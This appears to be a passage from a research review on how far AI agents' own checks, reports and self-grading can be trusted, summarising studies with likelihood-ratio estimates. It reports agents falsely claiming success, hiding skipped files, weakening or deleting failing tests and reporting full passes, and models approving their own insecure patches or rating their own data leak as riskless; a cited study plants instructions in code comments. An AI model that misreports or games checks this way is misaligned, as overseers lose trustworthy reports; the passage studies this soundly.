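Wang and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 of their 95 failed runs. The original error was a wrong decision in 16 of these, a fabrication in another 16, and a corrupted handoff in 6. In one type of corrupted handoff, the manager passed on a garbled task and the verifier then approved an answer to the wrong question. Misread observations and faulty instructions accounted for the rest. Some verifiers accepted a made-up fact, while others started from the same inputs as the agent they were checking and repeated its wrong decision, which is how correlated errors arise. In one run, a verifier noted that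 the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

### Evaluators that trust the whole conversation

Developers try to catch unsupported claims with groundedness evaluators, which check whether the evidence an agent was given or gathered supports its reply. The evaluator is often another language model. If the evidence includes everything the agent wrote earlier, the agent's own words can count as support for its reply.

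Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has a *Faithfulness Evaluator* that assesses whether the latest response is "grounded in the conversation history". The documentation defines that history as "All prior messages and tool executions", which includes the agent's own earlier messages. The documentation has no rule that excludes these messages or gives them less weight, but developers can add one by supplying their own instructions to the judge.

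The evaluator gives a score from 0 to 1, and 0.5 is enough to pass. Strands assigns 0.5 to a response with both faithful and unfaithful elements, so a reply can pass even if the judge detects that part of it is unsupported.

Arize makes software for monitoring AI systems. According to its documentation, its Hallucination evaluator also uses the conversation as its "source of truth", including earlier assistant turns, but those turns are "not counted as independent evidence for a claim". The evaluator treats user messages, tool results and retrieved content as authoritative. Arize tells developers to keep the role label on every turn, because without the labels the evaluator can't distinguish a tool result from an unverified claim by the assistant.

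This closes the transcript route if the judge follows the rule. The other routes stay open because the label identifies the channel the text came through, not who originally wrote it. The table applies each description to the routes above.

| What the agent's reply relies on | Strands | Arize |
|---|---|---|
| Its own earlier message | Part of the history that can support the reply | Not independent evidence |
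| Its own note, reopened with a file tool | Part of the history that can support the reply | Authoritative, as a tool result |
| A model's opinion returned by a tool | Part of the history that can support the reply | Authoritative, as a tool result |
| A second agent's approval | Part of the history that can support the reply | Authoritative if labelled as a tool result or user message, but not as an assistant turn |

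Both evaluators can still catch some errors. If a search returned nothing and the agent reports three results, the report contradicts the conversation, and either evaluator may catch it. But a passing score is not evidence that the reply is true. On the second day of the tax example, the reply "only checkout calculates tax" would be fully grounded in the notes file, but false if the invoice code also calculates tax.

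### Semantic laundering

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that loops like these come from the design of agent systems and that better models can't remove them. Their argument starts with warrant, which a proposition has when accepted rules of inference connect it to observations. A system commits semantic laundering when:

1. a proposition P₁ has weak warrant;
2. P₁ passes through a boundary, such as a tool call, an interface or a model;
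3. the output is a proposition P₂ with strong warrant; and
4. no step in between adds an observation or an externally validated rule.

Taken literally, the definition describes something that could never happen. On their account, only new observations or rules can strengthen warrant, so P₂ can't have stronger warrant than P₁ without them. The definition makes sense if "strong warrant" means the standing the system gives P₂, whether or not that standing is justified. Their examples fit this reading, since each describes a program that records a model's opinion as an observation.

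To prevent this, they propose sorting tools into three classes.

| Class | What the tool returns | Examples | Can the result count as an observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | The state of the outside world | Database query, sensor | Yes |
| Computation | A fixed transformation of existing observations | Sorting, filtering | Yes |
| Generator | New propositions | Language model output | No |

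These classes would separate "risk_expert" from a database, but they work less well for a tool that opens files, because one label would cover both the test runner's log and the agent's own notes. The system therefore has to record who or what produced each file.

A calculator raises a similar problem. If an agent guesses that a tax rate is 8 percent and asks for the tax on $50, the calculator will correctly return $4. If the true rate is 6 percent, that answer is wrong. The result of a fixed calculation is no more reliable than its inputs. Romanchuk and Bondar's definition accounts for this by requiring a computation to start from observations, but a system that simply labels the calculator as a computation tool would miss the problem.

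### The argument for inevitable self-licensing

Their main result, the Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing, concerns systems without these classes. It makes three assumptions:

1. The outputs of agents and tools belong to one type of proposition, P, and the system treats them as interchangeable.
2. The system accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. A function A gives each proposition a status (assertive, conditional or refusal), and propositions from language models may influence that status.

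The paper claims that circular justification is then inevitable. The proof sketch has six steps:

1. The agent's model, LLM₁, produces a proposition p₁.
2. A tool passes p₁ to a second model, LLM₂, which returns p₂.
3. By the second assumption, the system accepts p₂ as an observation.
4. By the third assumption, the system uses p₂ in deciding the status of p₁.
5. Since p₂ also belongs to P, a proposition of the same type determines the status of p₁.
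6. Therefore something "produced by the same epistemic process" as p₁ influences the status of p₁.

In the payment example, p₁ is the agent's claim that the change is dangerous, and p₂ is the expert tool's output, "High risk". The system records p₂ as an observation and is then more likely to let the agent assert p₁.

### What the proof establishes

The assumptions allow this loop but don't make it inevitable. Under the third, a model's propositions *may* influence a claim's status, but in the proof the system does use one. An agent whose only tool is a database can satisfy all three assumptions without asking a second model for an opinion. The argument shows that a system built this way has nothing to stop the loop. Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that other architectures can avoid it, but they call it inevitable within this one.

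The fifth step also does not prove circularity by itself. Under the first two assumptions, a thermometer reading is a member of P too, so the step would still hold if a thermometer replaced LLM₂, which would not make the result circular. The charge of circularity therefore depends on the phrase "same epistemic process" in the sixth step, but no assumption establishes that p₁ and p₂ share a process. In the sample code, they come from different models.

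Even if p₁ and p₂ share a process, in the broad sense that language models wrote both, the proof shows only that p₂ influences the status of p₁. The same conclusion would follow if LLM₂ had rejected the claim and the system had lowered its status. Whether the influence is justified depends on the likelihood ratio of LLM₂'s approval, and nothing in the proof shows that this ratio is 1.

One way a second model can add information is by having access to something the first model lacked, such as the invoice code in the tax example. Under Romanchuk and Bondar's definition, this is new support because it introduces an observation. Yet their sample code rates every statement from a generator as "weak", even when the generator accurately reports what is in a file it has just opened.

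It may also make different errors from the same information. The measurements in the previous section show that models share many of their mistakes, but far from all. Even a fresh call to the same model can help. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 identified 87 percent of its own mistakes. If GPT-4 approved only the other 13 percent of false claims, its approval would have a likelihood ratio of at most 7.7, and possibly much lower, depending on how many correct claims it rejected.

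Romanchuk and Bondar write that their theorem needs no measurements because it follows from its premises. Such a proof would be enough to show which loops a design permits, but not to support their further claim that better models and calibrated judges can't fix the problem.

The best defense of the paper is that it is about record-keeping. A model's approval may have a likelihood ratio of 1, 3 or 7, but a system that stores it in the same way as a database reading will treat all three alike. An auditor who later asks what a decision was based on will find only that a tool returned the result, and can't discount the approval for shared errors without knowing that a model wrote it. A better model would make the approval more accurate, but the record still wouldn't show that it was an approval.

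This reply succeeds without the theorem. It supports labelling a model's opinions as opinions, but not the stronger view that they have no value as evidence. Romanchuk and Bondar might answer that a model works by chance and so can't provide a validated rule. But many medical tests also give wrong results at random, and doctors can use them because their error rates are known. If "risk_expert" labelled its answer as an untested opinion from GPT-5.2, the system would no longer treat it as an observation. A developer could then test the tool on past changes whose outcomes are known and weight its answers by how accurate it was.

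## Reports of finished work and tests the agent writes for itself

An agent that thinks it has fixed the tax bug can write "the bug is fixed". It can also write a test that places a discounted order, run it and report the result. Running the test adds an observation that the claim alone doesn't provide. But the agent chose what to test, so if it misunderstood the task, the same misunderstanding can shape both the fix and the test. Researchers have measured how reliable reports and tests are by comparing them with outcomes that the agent didn't decide.

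### Claims of success after a failure

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for an agent's claim to have completed a task when the state of the environment shows otherwise. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database has no record of it.

Advani studied 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service that grades each run by the final state of the database. Agents failed 1,730 of the runs. They claimed success in almost half of the failed airline and retail runs, but in only 3 percent of the failed telecom runs. In telecom, the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently, which may reduce false claims, but Advani cautions that one such domain is not enough to establish the cause. The share of failures in which the agent claimed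 success also varied by model, from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons before it answers, but it tended to use that reasoning to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

These shares limit the likelihood ratio of a claim of success. For agents that claim success in 45 percent of their failures, the claim is at most about 2.2 times as likely after a success as after a failure.

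The limit is lower in AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents handle email, payments and other personal apps, then write "success" or "fail" to a database. Two of the four agent designs Advani examined wrote "success" whenever they finished, so their status had a ratio of 1. The other two sometimes wrote "fail", but they wrote "success" in 75.8 percent of the failures for which they left a status, so their ratio was at most 1.3. These agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, but *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a frontier agent that claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds of work on a sign-up page, though 56 percent of the rounds brought none.

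Developers often ask a model judge to catch such claims. Advani tested five judges on tau2-bench with five prompts each, including a checklist, an instruction to go through the run turn by turn, and a version with the agent's own words removed. He scored them by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best of the 25 combinations was Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the run without the agent's closing message, which scored 0.640. The same judge scored 0.576 with that message included. None of the other four judges scored above 0.573 with any prompt. Giving judges the full task specification, which the agents never had, didn't help.

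The judges seem to have responded to the agents' wording. They rated failures that ended in a confident claim as more complete than failures the agent admitted.

A simple classifier that Advani trained on word frequencies did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. When it flagged a tenth of all runs for human review, it caught 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent for the best judge. But it had learned how particular agents phrase things in particular settings. Its score fell below 0.7 when he trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. In a small trial, rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both the classifier and the judges in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases.

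### Reviews that skipped files

An agent can also misreport how much work it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. Every set fit in each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as covered if a single line unique to it appeared in a tool result, so an agent could get credit for a file it had barely looked at.

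Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5 percent it didn't mention the gap, so about 80 percent of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. That share ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. A model judge sorted the reports using a list of covered files that a program had computed from the tool calls, so the judge didn't have to rely on the agent's account.

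A user also learns little when a report mentions no gap. Only 32 percent of all reviews covered every file. A gap was mentioned in 152 reports, and of the other 988, at most 366, or 37 percent, came from complete reviews.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects, compared with 32 percent for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted skipping files missed 77 percent, but their users knew that someone still had to review the rest.

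When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents, more reviews covered every file. But reports on the reviews that remained incomplete were no more candid, and 83 to 100 percent of them, depending on the model, did not disclose that files had been missed. Training may not have solved the problem either. OpenAI had reported that its o3 model made fewer false claims after being trained on impossible tasks and rewarded for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews, though we can't tell how much the training helped without a version that didn't receive it.

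These rates don't apply to agent work in general. The benchmark has only five scenarios, and its designers made them large and complex because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

A false report also doesn't show that the agent was lying. In *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that reports "All tests passed" when the log records a failure. They would call the report dishonest only with evidence that the agent judged the suite to have failed, such as a statement in its reasoning that it had. Without that evidence, the report is still wrong, but it may or may not be dishonest. The distinction matters to someone trying to repair the agent, but a user deciding whether to believe the next report needs only the error rates.

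### Real tests behind a false "done"

When agents make false reports in ordinary use, they have often done real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, and found that 37 percent contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or didn't support. Of 339 separately collected claims that agents conceded were wrong after a user objected, 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved.

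In one of these cases, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user had asked it to update was unchanged. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", citing a health check that had passed for an older version. A third tried to fix a plugin that hung on startup and tested it with a stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds and the agent said the plugin should now start normally, but it hung again when the user tried it. All three agents cited real observations, but the observations were about something other than the claim.

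A model that compares each claim with the records can find many of these mismatches. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra and gave it a list of the ways reports tend to go wrong. It caught 87 percent of the unsupported claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unsupported. Given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60 percent. The detector did much better than Advani's judges, but those were older models, and they had the harder task of deciding whether a task had succeeded in the database, rather than whether the records support a statement. If an agent truthfully reports that its tests pass, such a detector should approve the claim, even if the tests check the wrong thing.

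### What a passed check is worth

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how far an agent's own checks can be trusted. They ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench2.1, which agents solve by typing commands in a terminal. Three model judges read each run and marked when the agent first had a complete candidate solution. The judges also recorded whether the agent then checked it and what the check's output showed. The researchers replayed the agent's commands in a fresh environment up to that point and ran the benchmark's official grader on the result. For nearly every candidate, they could then compare the outcome of the agent's own check with the official grade.

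Agents checked 99.53 percent of their candidates without being instructed to. The checks flagged an error in 61.43 percent of the wrong candidates and passed 90.25 percent of the right ones. Only 51.52 percent of the candidates that passed were right. Of the candidates in which a check flagged an error, 92.65 percent were wrong.

The likelihood ratios follow from the first two of these rates:

P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong) ≈ 0.9025 / (1 − 0.6143) = 0.9025 / 0.3857 ≈ 2.3

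P(error | wrong) / P(error | right) ≥ 0.6143 / (1 − 0.9025) = 0.6143 / 0.0975 ≈ 6.3

The second figure is a minimum because it counts as false alarms a few cases where the candidate was right but the check gave no usable result. Both figures are approximate because Luo and colleagues averaged the rates across ten models, but they fit the other results. About 32 percent of first candidates were right. A ratio of 2.3 raises the probability that a candidate is right to 52 percent after a pass, and a ratio of 6.3 in the other direction lowers it to 7 percent after an error.

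An agent's check is therefore better evidence against its work than for it. This holds for each of the ten models separately. The table shows four of them, with ratios calculated from each model's own rates.

| Model | First candidates that were right | Right after a pass | Ratio for a pass | Ratio for an error | Exposed errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 30% | 3.1 | 9.4 | 24% |
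| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 63% | 2.0 | 7.8 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 67% | 2.1 | 5.7 | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 64% | 1.8 | 5.9 | 75% |
| Average of ten models | 32% | 52% | 2.3 | 6.3 | 49% |

Candidates that pass GPT-5.5's own checks are correct about twice as often as candidates that pass the small Qwen model's. This is because GPT-5.5 produces better candidates to begin with, not because it checks them better. Its checks exposed only half of its wrong candidates, while the small model's exposed 70 percent, probably because a strong model makes fewer blatant mistakes and the ones that remain are harder to find.

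The annotation rules affect these numbers. The judges counted narrow checks as passes, including one that only confirmed that a file existed, so a pass on a thorough test suite may well be worth more than 2.3. They also counted an error as exposed if it was visible in the output, even if the agent overlooked it, so the agents' own detection rate may be lower than 61 percent. On 20 runs, the three judges agreed with human labels only 77 to 87 percent of the time.

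Even when a check exposed an error in a wrong candidate, agents ended with a right solution in only 49.36 percent of cases. In one success, GLM-5.2 had to complete a formal proof that a + b = b + a. Its first attempt failed to compile, the compiler's message identified the faulty line, and the second attempt succeeded. Such repairs account for most of the improvement between first candidates and final solutions, from 32 to 57 percent right on average, so checking is useful even when a final pass is weak evidence that the solution is right.

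The proof task is a favourable case because the compiler decides what counts as a valid proof, so the agent can't get that wrong. In most programming work, the agent has to decide for itself what counts as a correct result.

### Tests that share the mistake

Suppose a shop charges 10 percent tax, and a customer has a $20 discount on a $100 order. The tax should be $8, which is 10 percent of $80, but a bug makes it $16. An agent changes the code to charge $10 because it wrongly treats the full price as taxable, then writes a test that expects $10. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, as a good test should, but the tax is still wrong.

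*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, in which code and tests based on the same reading of a task fail on the same inputs. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the same reading, for instance from the first agent's code or explanations. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) adds that if a model writes its tests after its code, any faulty code is already in the context and can influence what the tests expect.

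The failures of *TDD-Agent* (2026), a system that writes tests and revises its code until the two agree, fit this explanation. In most of them, the final code passed the system's own tests but failed the project's held-out tests. Less than a tenth of the failures came from conflicts in which a bad test led the agent to break good code, or bad code led it to discard a good test.

Even an agent that understands the task may test only the cases it had in mind. *VerifierBench* (2026), in which agents write programs that grade solutions, calls one version of this "confirmatory self-testing". A grading program by Qwen3.7 Plus treated a missing optional argument as empty instead of using the documented default. The model tested whether its program accepted good solutions, but every solution it used for this check supplied the argument. The tests therefore missed the mistake, and more tests of the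 same kind would have missed it too.

This may be why the number of tests is such weak evidence that an agent solved its task. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) studied the tests agents write while fixing bugs in real projects. According to the review *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved. Many of the tests were used to observe the program's behaviour, with few assertions about what it should be. Prompting agents to write more or fewer tests didn't significantly change how many tasks they solved. As evidence that an agent solved a task, the fact that it wrote tests therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

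An agent can also change a test until it passes. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), an agent replaced a test that required the value 5 with one that accepted almost any value except zero or nothing. In another suite, the agent couldn't get one test to pass, so it deleted that test and reported a 100 percent pass rate for the rest, which was correct.

### When a failing test means little

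The asymmetry depends on false alarms being rare, as they were on TerminalBench2.1. Other studies found many more.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write test suites from a specification alone, then ran the suites on correct code written by a human programmer. Depending on the model, the correct code passed only 30 to 56 percent of the suites. On wrong code for the same request, the suites' failure rate ranged from 13 percent for Claude Fable 5 to 84 percent for GLM-5.2. GPT-5.6's suites failed the correct code more often than the wrong code, so a failure would be slight evidence that the code was right. This difference could easily be due to chance, because the wrong code came from only ten repositories. The high rate of false alarms is based on more data.

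The difference from Luo and colleagues' results probably comes from whose code the agent is testing. A specification leaves many details open, and an agent that tests its own code has already settled them in its own way. Its tests therefore seldom reject a legitimate choice, but they also seldom catch the agent's misunderstandings. Tests written without seeing the code catch more of these misunderstandings but also raise more false alarms.

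Bug reports are also hard to turn into tests. *REAgent* (2026) counted a test as correct if it reproduced the reported bug and passed after the official fix. When models wrote tests directly, only 13 percent met this standard. A more careful method raised the share to between 23 and 46 percent. Tests that pass or fail at random also cause false alarms. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared agents' and people's tests across more than 200,000 files and found that the agents' tests covered more edge cases, such as zeros and missing values, but were more likely to behave unpredictably.

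In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents add features to a program in stages, the agents' own tests were nearly uninformative, whether they passed or failed. Agents ended 73.8 percent of stages with their own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7 percent passed the benchmark's hidden tests, compared with 50.4 percent of all stages and 45.2 percent of those that ended with a failing self-test. These shares imply that a final pass multiplies the odds of passing the hidden tests by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, and a final failure divides them by only about 1.2.

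Timing may explain part of the gap between these ratios and the ones from TerminalBench2.1. Luo and colleagues looked at the first check of a candidate, before the agent had reacted to it, while *FeatureArc* looked at the last check. By then the agent has usually reworked its code until the tests pass, which can make a pass weaker evidence that the code is correct. The failures that remain are ones the agent decided to leave alone. The tasks and models also differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much timing contributes.

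Agents in *FeatureArc* usually dismissed the failures they left behind, and they seldom had good grounds for it. An agent can check whether a failure is new by running the failing test on the code from before its latest change. If the test fails there too, the change didn't cause the failure. Agents did this in only 23 of 321 cases.

### Training agents to check and repair

Luo and colleagues also tried to train models to check their work better. Usually, a weaker model is trained to imitate a strong one that solves tasks from start to finish, so it learns to check the strong model's solutions, whose flaws differ from its own. Luo and colleagues instead had the weaker model produce a complete candidate solution. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, then took over in the same environment, checked the candidate, repaired it if necessary and checked it again. They kept only runs whose final result passed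 an official grader, and trained the weaker model to imitate only GLM-5.2's part.

The new method raised the share of TerminalBench2.1 tasks that the students solved from 26.6 to 36.3 percent for Qwen3.5-9B, from 46.4 to 63.3 percent for Qwen3.5-27B, and from 38.2 to 49.8 percent for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Training the students to imitate whole solutions to the same tasks brought smaller gains. It also lowered the smallest model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in real projects, from 62.0 to 36.1 percent, while the new method lowered it only to 59.8 percent.

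On average, 7.2 points of the gain came from what the students did after their first complete candidate, and 5.5 points came from better first candidates, although the training never covered producing them. These points measure solved tasks, and a model can solve more tasks by repairing more of the errors it finds, without its passes becoming more reliable. A developer would therefore have to measure the likelihood ratio again after training. Every example the students trained on had passed a grader that neither they nor GLM-5.2 controlled, so the students didn't learn from their own verdicts.

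## What happens when a model grades its own work

A test suite cannot show whether a report is clear, or whether a patch opens a security hole that nobody thought to test for. Developers often ask a language model to judge these things, and it is often the same model that did the work. For example, a coding agent may review its own pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) before anyone merges it, or an assistant may decide whether a command it just proposed is safe to run.

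Two biases can distort a model's verdicts on its own work. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same action more favourably when it appears as the model's own earlier action. Researchers can measure it by placing the same patch at different points in a conversation and comparing the ratings. Self-preference bias is a model judge's tendency to favour its own text more than the text's quality warrants. Measuring this bias requires an independent assessment of the text's quality, and results differ between studies largely because they assess quality in different ways.

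### One patch in three places

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models fix bugs in real software projects and rate the fixes for correctness. They asked for the ratings in three ways, which would look like this in the tax example:

- **Same turn:** the user asks the agent to fix the tax bug and rate its fix, and the agent does both in one reply.
- **Previous turn:** the fix already stands in the conversation as the agent's last message, and the user then asks for a rating.
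- **Fresh context:** a new conversation opens with a user message that contains the fix, and nothing suggests that the model wrote it.

Khullar and colleagues used the projects' own tests to determine which patches were correct. They scored the ratings by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

GPT-5's ratings of its own patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect patch, GPT-5 ranked the two in the wrong order about 1% of the time in a fresh context and 11% of the time in the same turn.

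Most of this drop came from wrong patches, whose ratings rose more than those of right ones. A uniform increase would do less harm. If a model added one point to every rating, a developer could raise the passing mark by one point and the same patches would pass. But when the ratings of wrong patches move closer to those of right ones, no passing mark restores the old separation, and approval becomes weaker evidence that a patch is right.

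The bias also affected judgments of safety. Khullar and colleagues planted instructions to use insecure methods in code comments that appeared to come from the project's maintainers. They kept only the patches in which a model had followed these instructions. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as their own work as when they saw it in a fresh context. Every patch in this test contained a vulnerability, so the result can't show whether models also became more likely to approve safe patches.

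In a simulation where an AI assistant could forward confidential documents to outsiders, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the same leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the security risk of code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

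### Why fixed examples flatter a self-monitor

A test of self-monitoring can miss the bias entirely if the model didn't write the patches it rates. A developer would probably build such a test by collecting patches with known outcomes, inserting each one into a conversation as if the model had written it, and comparing the model's ratings with the outcomes. This is convenient because the same patches work for every model.

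Khullar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate GPT-5's patches in the same-turn and previous-turn formats, and the AUROC was 0.99 in both. A developer who saw only this result would conclude that the format does no harm. In deployment, however, the model rates patches it has just written, and GPT-5's results on its own patches show how much worse the ratings can be. A passing score chosen from the fixed examples would then let through more wrong patches than the developer expected.

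The ratings became less accurate when a model graded its own patch and the patch appeared as one of the model's own messages. Neither condition was enough alone. GPT-5 rated its own patches accurately in a fresh context, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches accurately even when they appeared as Claude's own messages. Khullar and colleagues found the same pattern when they had many models rate one another's patches, and the bias was strongest when a model graded its own. They suspect that models somehow recognise their own output, but they have not found the mechanism.

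The bias can sometimes appear even with fixed examples. Models underestimated the risk of some computer actions, such as following a link in a scam email, even though the researchers had written the scenarios in advance. On a set of fixed essays about ethical dilemmas, presenting the essay as the model's own made three of ten models more lenient on average and seven stricter. A developer therefore can't treat a result from fixed examples as a lower or upper limit on the bias in actual use.

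Khullar and colleagues used short conversations and bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix. The newest models they tested were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025. No one has yet measured the bias over hundreds of steps, or after the harness has replaced a long transcript with a summary.

### Whether a model can correct itself

A poor rating matters most if it leads the agent to fix the problem. Researchers call revision without outside help, such as search results, code output, or a person's comments, "intrinsic self-correction". *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) traces doubts about it to a 2023 study by Huang and others, which showed that models often fail to improve their answers to reasoning problems when asked to correct them without feedback. A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concluded that self-correction works in tasks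 where reliable external feedback is available.

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones when asked to correct themselves.

These studies left open whether models couldn't recognise their mistakes or simply didn't look for them. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by putting the same mistake in different places. In one condition, a user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1 is 3". In the other, the wrong answer stands at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. Tsui then calculated a "blind spot":

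blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0 percent means that the model recovers from errors in its own reply as often as from errors in a user's message, and a blind spot of 100 percent means that it never recovers from errors in its own reply. The average was 64.5 percent across 14 open models that answered without a separate reasoning phase, and the figure for Claude Sonnet 4 was 41.4 percent. These models had the knowledge to fix many of the errors, since they fixed them when a user made them.

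Tsui inserted the errors himself, so the 64.5 percent does not estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. He also tested mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When he presented these as a user's mistakes, the models caught 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. In at least that share of cases, the models had the knowledge to catch the mistake but had not used it. In the rest, they may not have known the right answer.

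Khullar and colleagues asked models for a rating, whereas Tsui's models were not asked to check anything and could simply end the reply. This difference may explain why Khullar and colleagues found that models rated other authors' patches well, even when the patches stood in the models' own messages, while Tsui's models had a blind spot for inserted errors. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3 percent on average, which suggests that the models mostly lacked a prompt to look again.

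Training seems to explain why they lacked it. Tsui counted words that signal a correction, such as "wait" and "however", in public training data. In ordinary collections of questions and answers, the median example contained none. In two of the large collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections, which cut its blind spot by 76.0 percent. The test was largely mathematical, but nearly all the training examples were about other subjects.

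Models already trained to reason had little or no blind spot, and some recovered slightly more often from errors in their own replies than from errors in a user's. The 2025 result therefore applies better to models that answer immediately than to the reasoning models that now do most agent work. Reasoning models may still grade themselves unfairly. Reasoning lets a model abandon a mistake before it commits to an answer, but self-attribution bias affects how it judges an answer it has already given, and Khullar and colleagues found that bias in reasoning models too.

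Tsui's test also can't show how "Wait" affects correct answers, because every item contained an error. A model that doubted everything might recover from more errors but also abandon more correct answers.

Detecting errors and correcting them may be separate skills. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested three models on hard school mathematics problems and measured how often each detected and corrected its own errors. Detection rates ranged from 10 percent, for Claude, to 82 percent. Yet Claude corrected 29 percent of its errors, so it must have repaired some that it hadn't flagged, perhaps by solving the problem afresh. If so, a model's statement that it sees no mistake is a poor guide to whether a second attempt would help.

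The paper's main claim is that weaker models correct a larger share of their errors. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8 percent of its errors and DeepSeek corrected 16.7 percent. But DeepSeek answered 94 percent of 500 problems correctly, so it made only about 30 errors and corrected about five of them. The difference between the models could easily be due to chance. The paper suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which resist correction, but DeepSeek made too few errors to test that.

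### When preferring one's own text is a bias

Suppose a model judges its own answers against another model's and picks its own 70 percent of the time. It may be fair if its answers really are better 70 percent of the time. Early studies of self-preference often reported only the judge's choices, so a model could appear biased when its answers were actually better.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the problem as an equation:

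P(the judge picks its own answer) = σ(δ + b)

Here δ is how much better the judge's answer is than the other one, b is the judge's bias towards itself, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability (zero becomes 50 percent). A high pick rate can come from a large δ or a large b. To remove the effect of quality, they subtract the rate at which an unbiased judge would pick the same answers:

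DBG score = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

DBG stands for the difference between the biased judge and a "gold" judge, which combines the votes of three models from outside the families under test. In one comparison with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers, picking them 52.3 percent of the time while the gold judge picked them 54.5 percent of the time. Llama picked Qwen's answers 50.0 percent of the time, so comparing the two models' judgments without the gold judge would have suggested that Qwen favored itself.

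The correction depends on how accurate the gold judges are. They agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons. Many of the disagreements cancelled out, so one model's win rate was 66 percent according to the gold judges and 63 percent according to the humans. But that three-point gap is larger than some of the DBG scores, so a score of two or three points is weak evidence of bias.

The score also depends on how closely matched the models are. Suppose a judge has a bias of b = 0.4. Against an equal rival, it picks its own answer 60 percent of the time instead of 50, a DBG score of 10 points. If its answers are much better (δ = 2), the same bias raises the rate from 88 to 92 percent, a score of less than 4 points. Scores from different pairings therefore don't reliably rank judges by bias.

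This matters for one of the study's main findings, that larger models are less biased. When paired with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B had 2.1. But a very small model may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. If gold judges preferred its answers only 8 percent of the time and it chose at random, it would pick its own answers 50 percent of the time and score 42 points without favouring itself.

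### Telling bias from guesswork

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from a third model that was also worse than the rival's, and measured again. If the judge votes for the substitute just as often, its votes for its own answers reflect poor judgment on those questions rather than bias toward itself.

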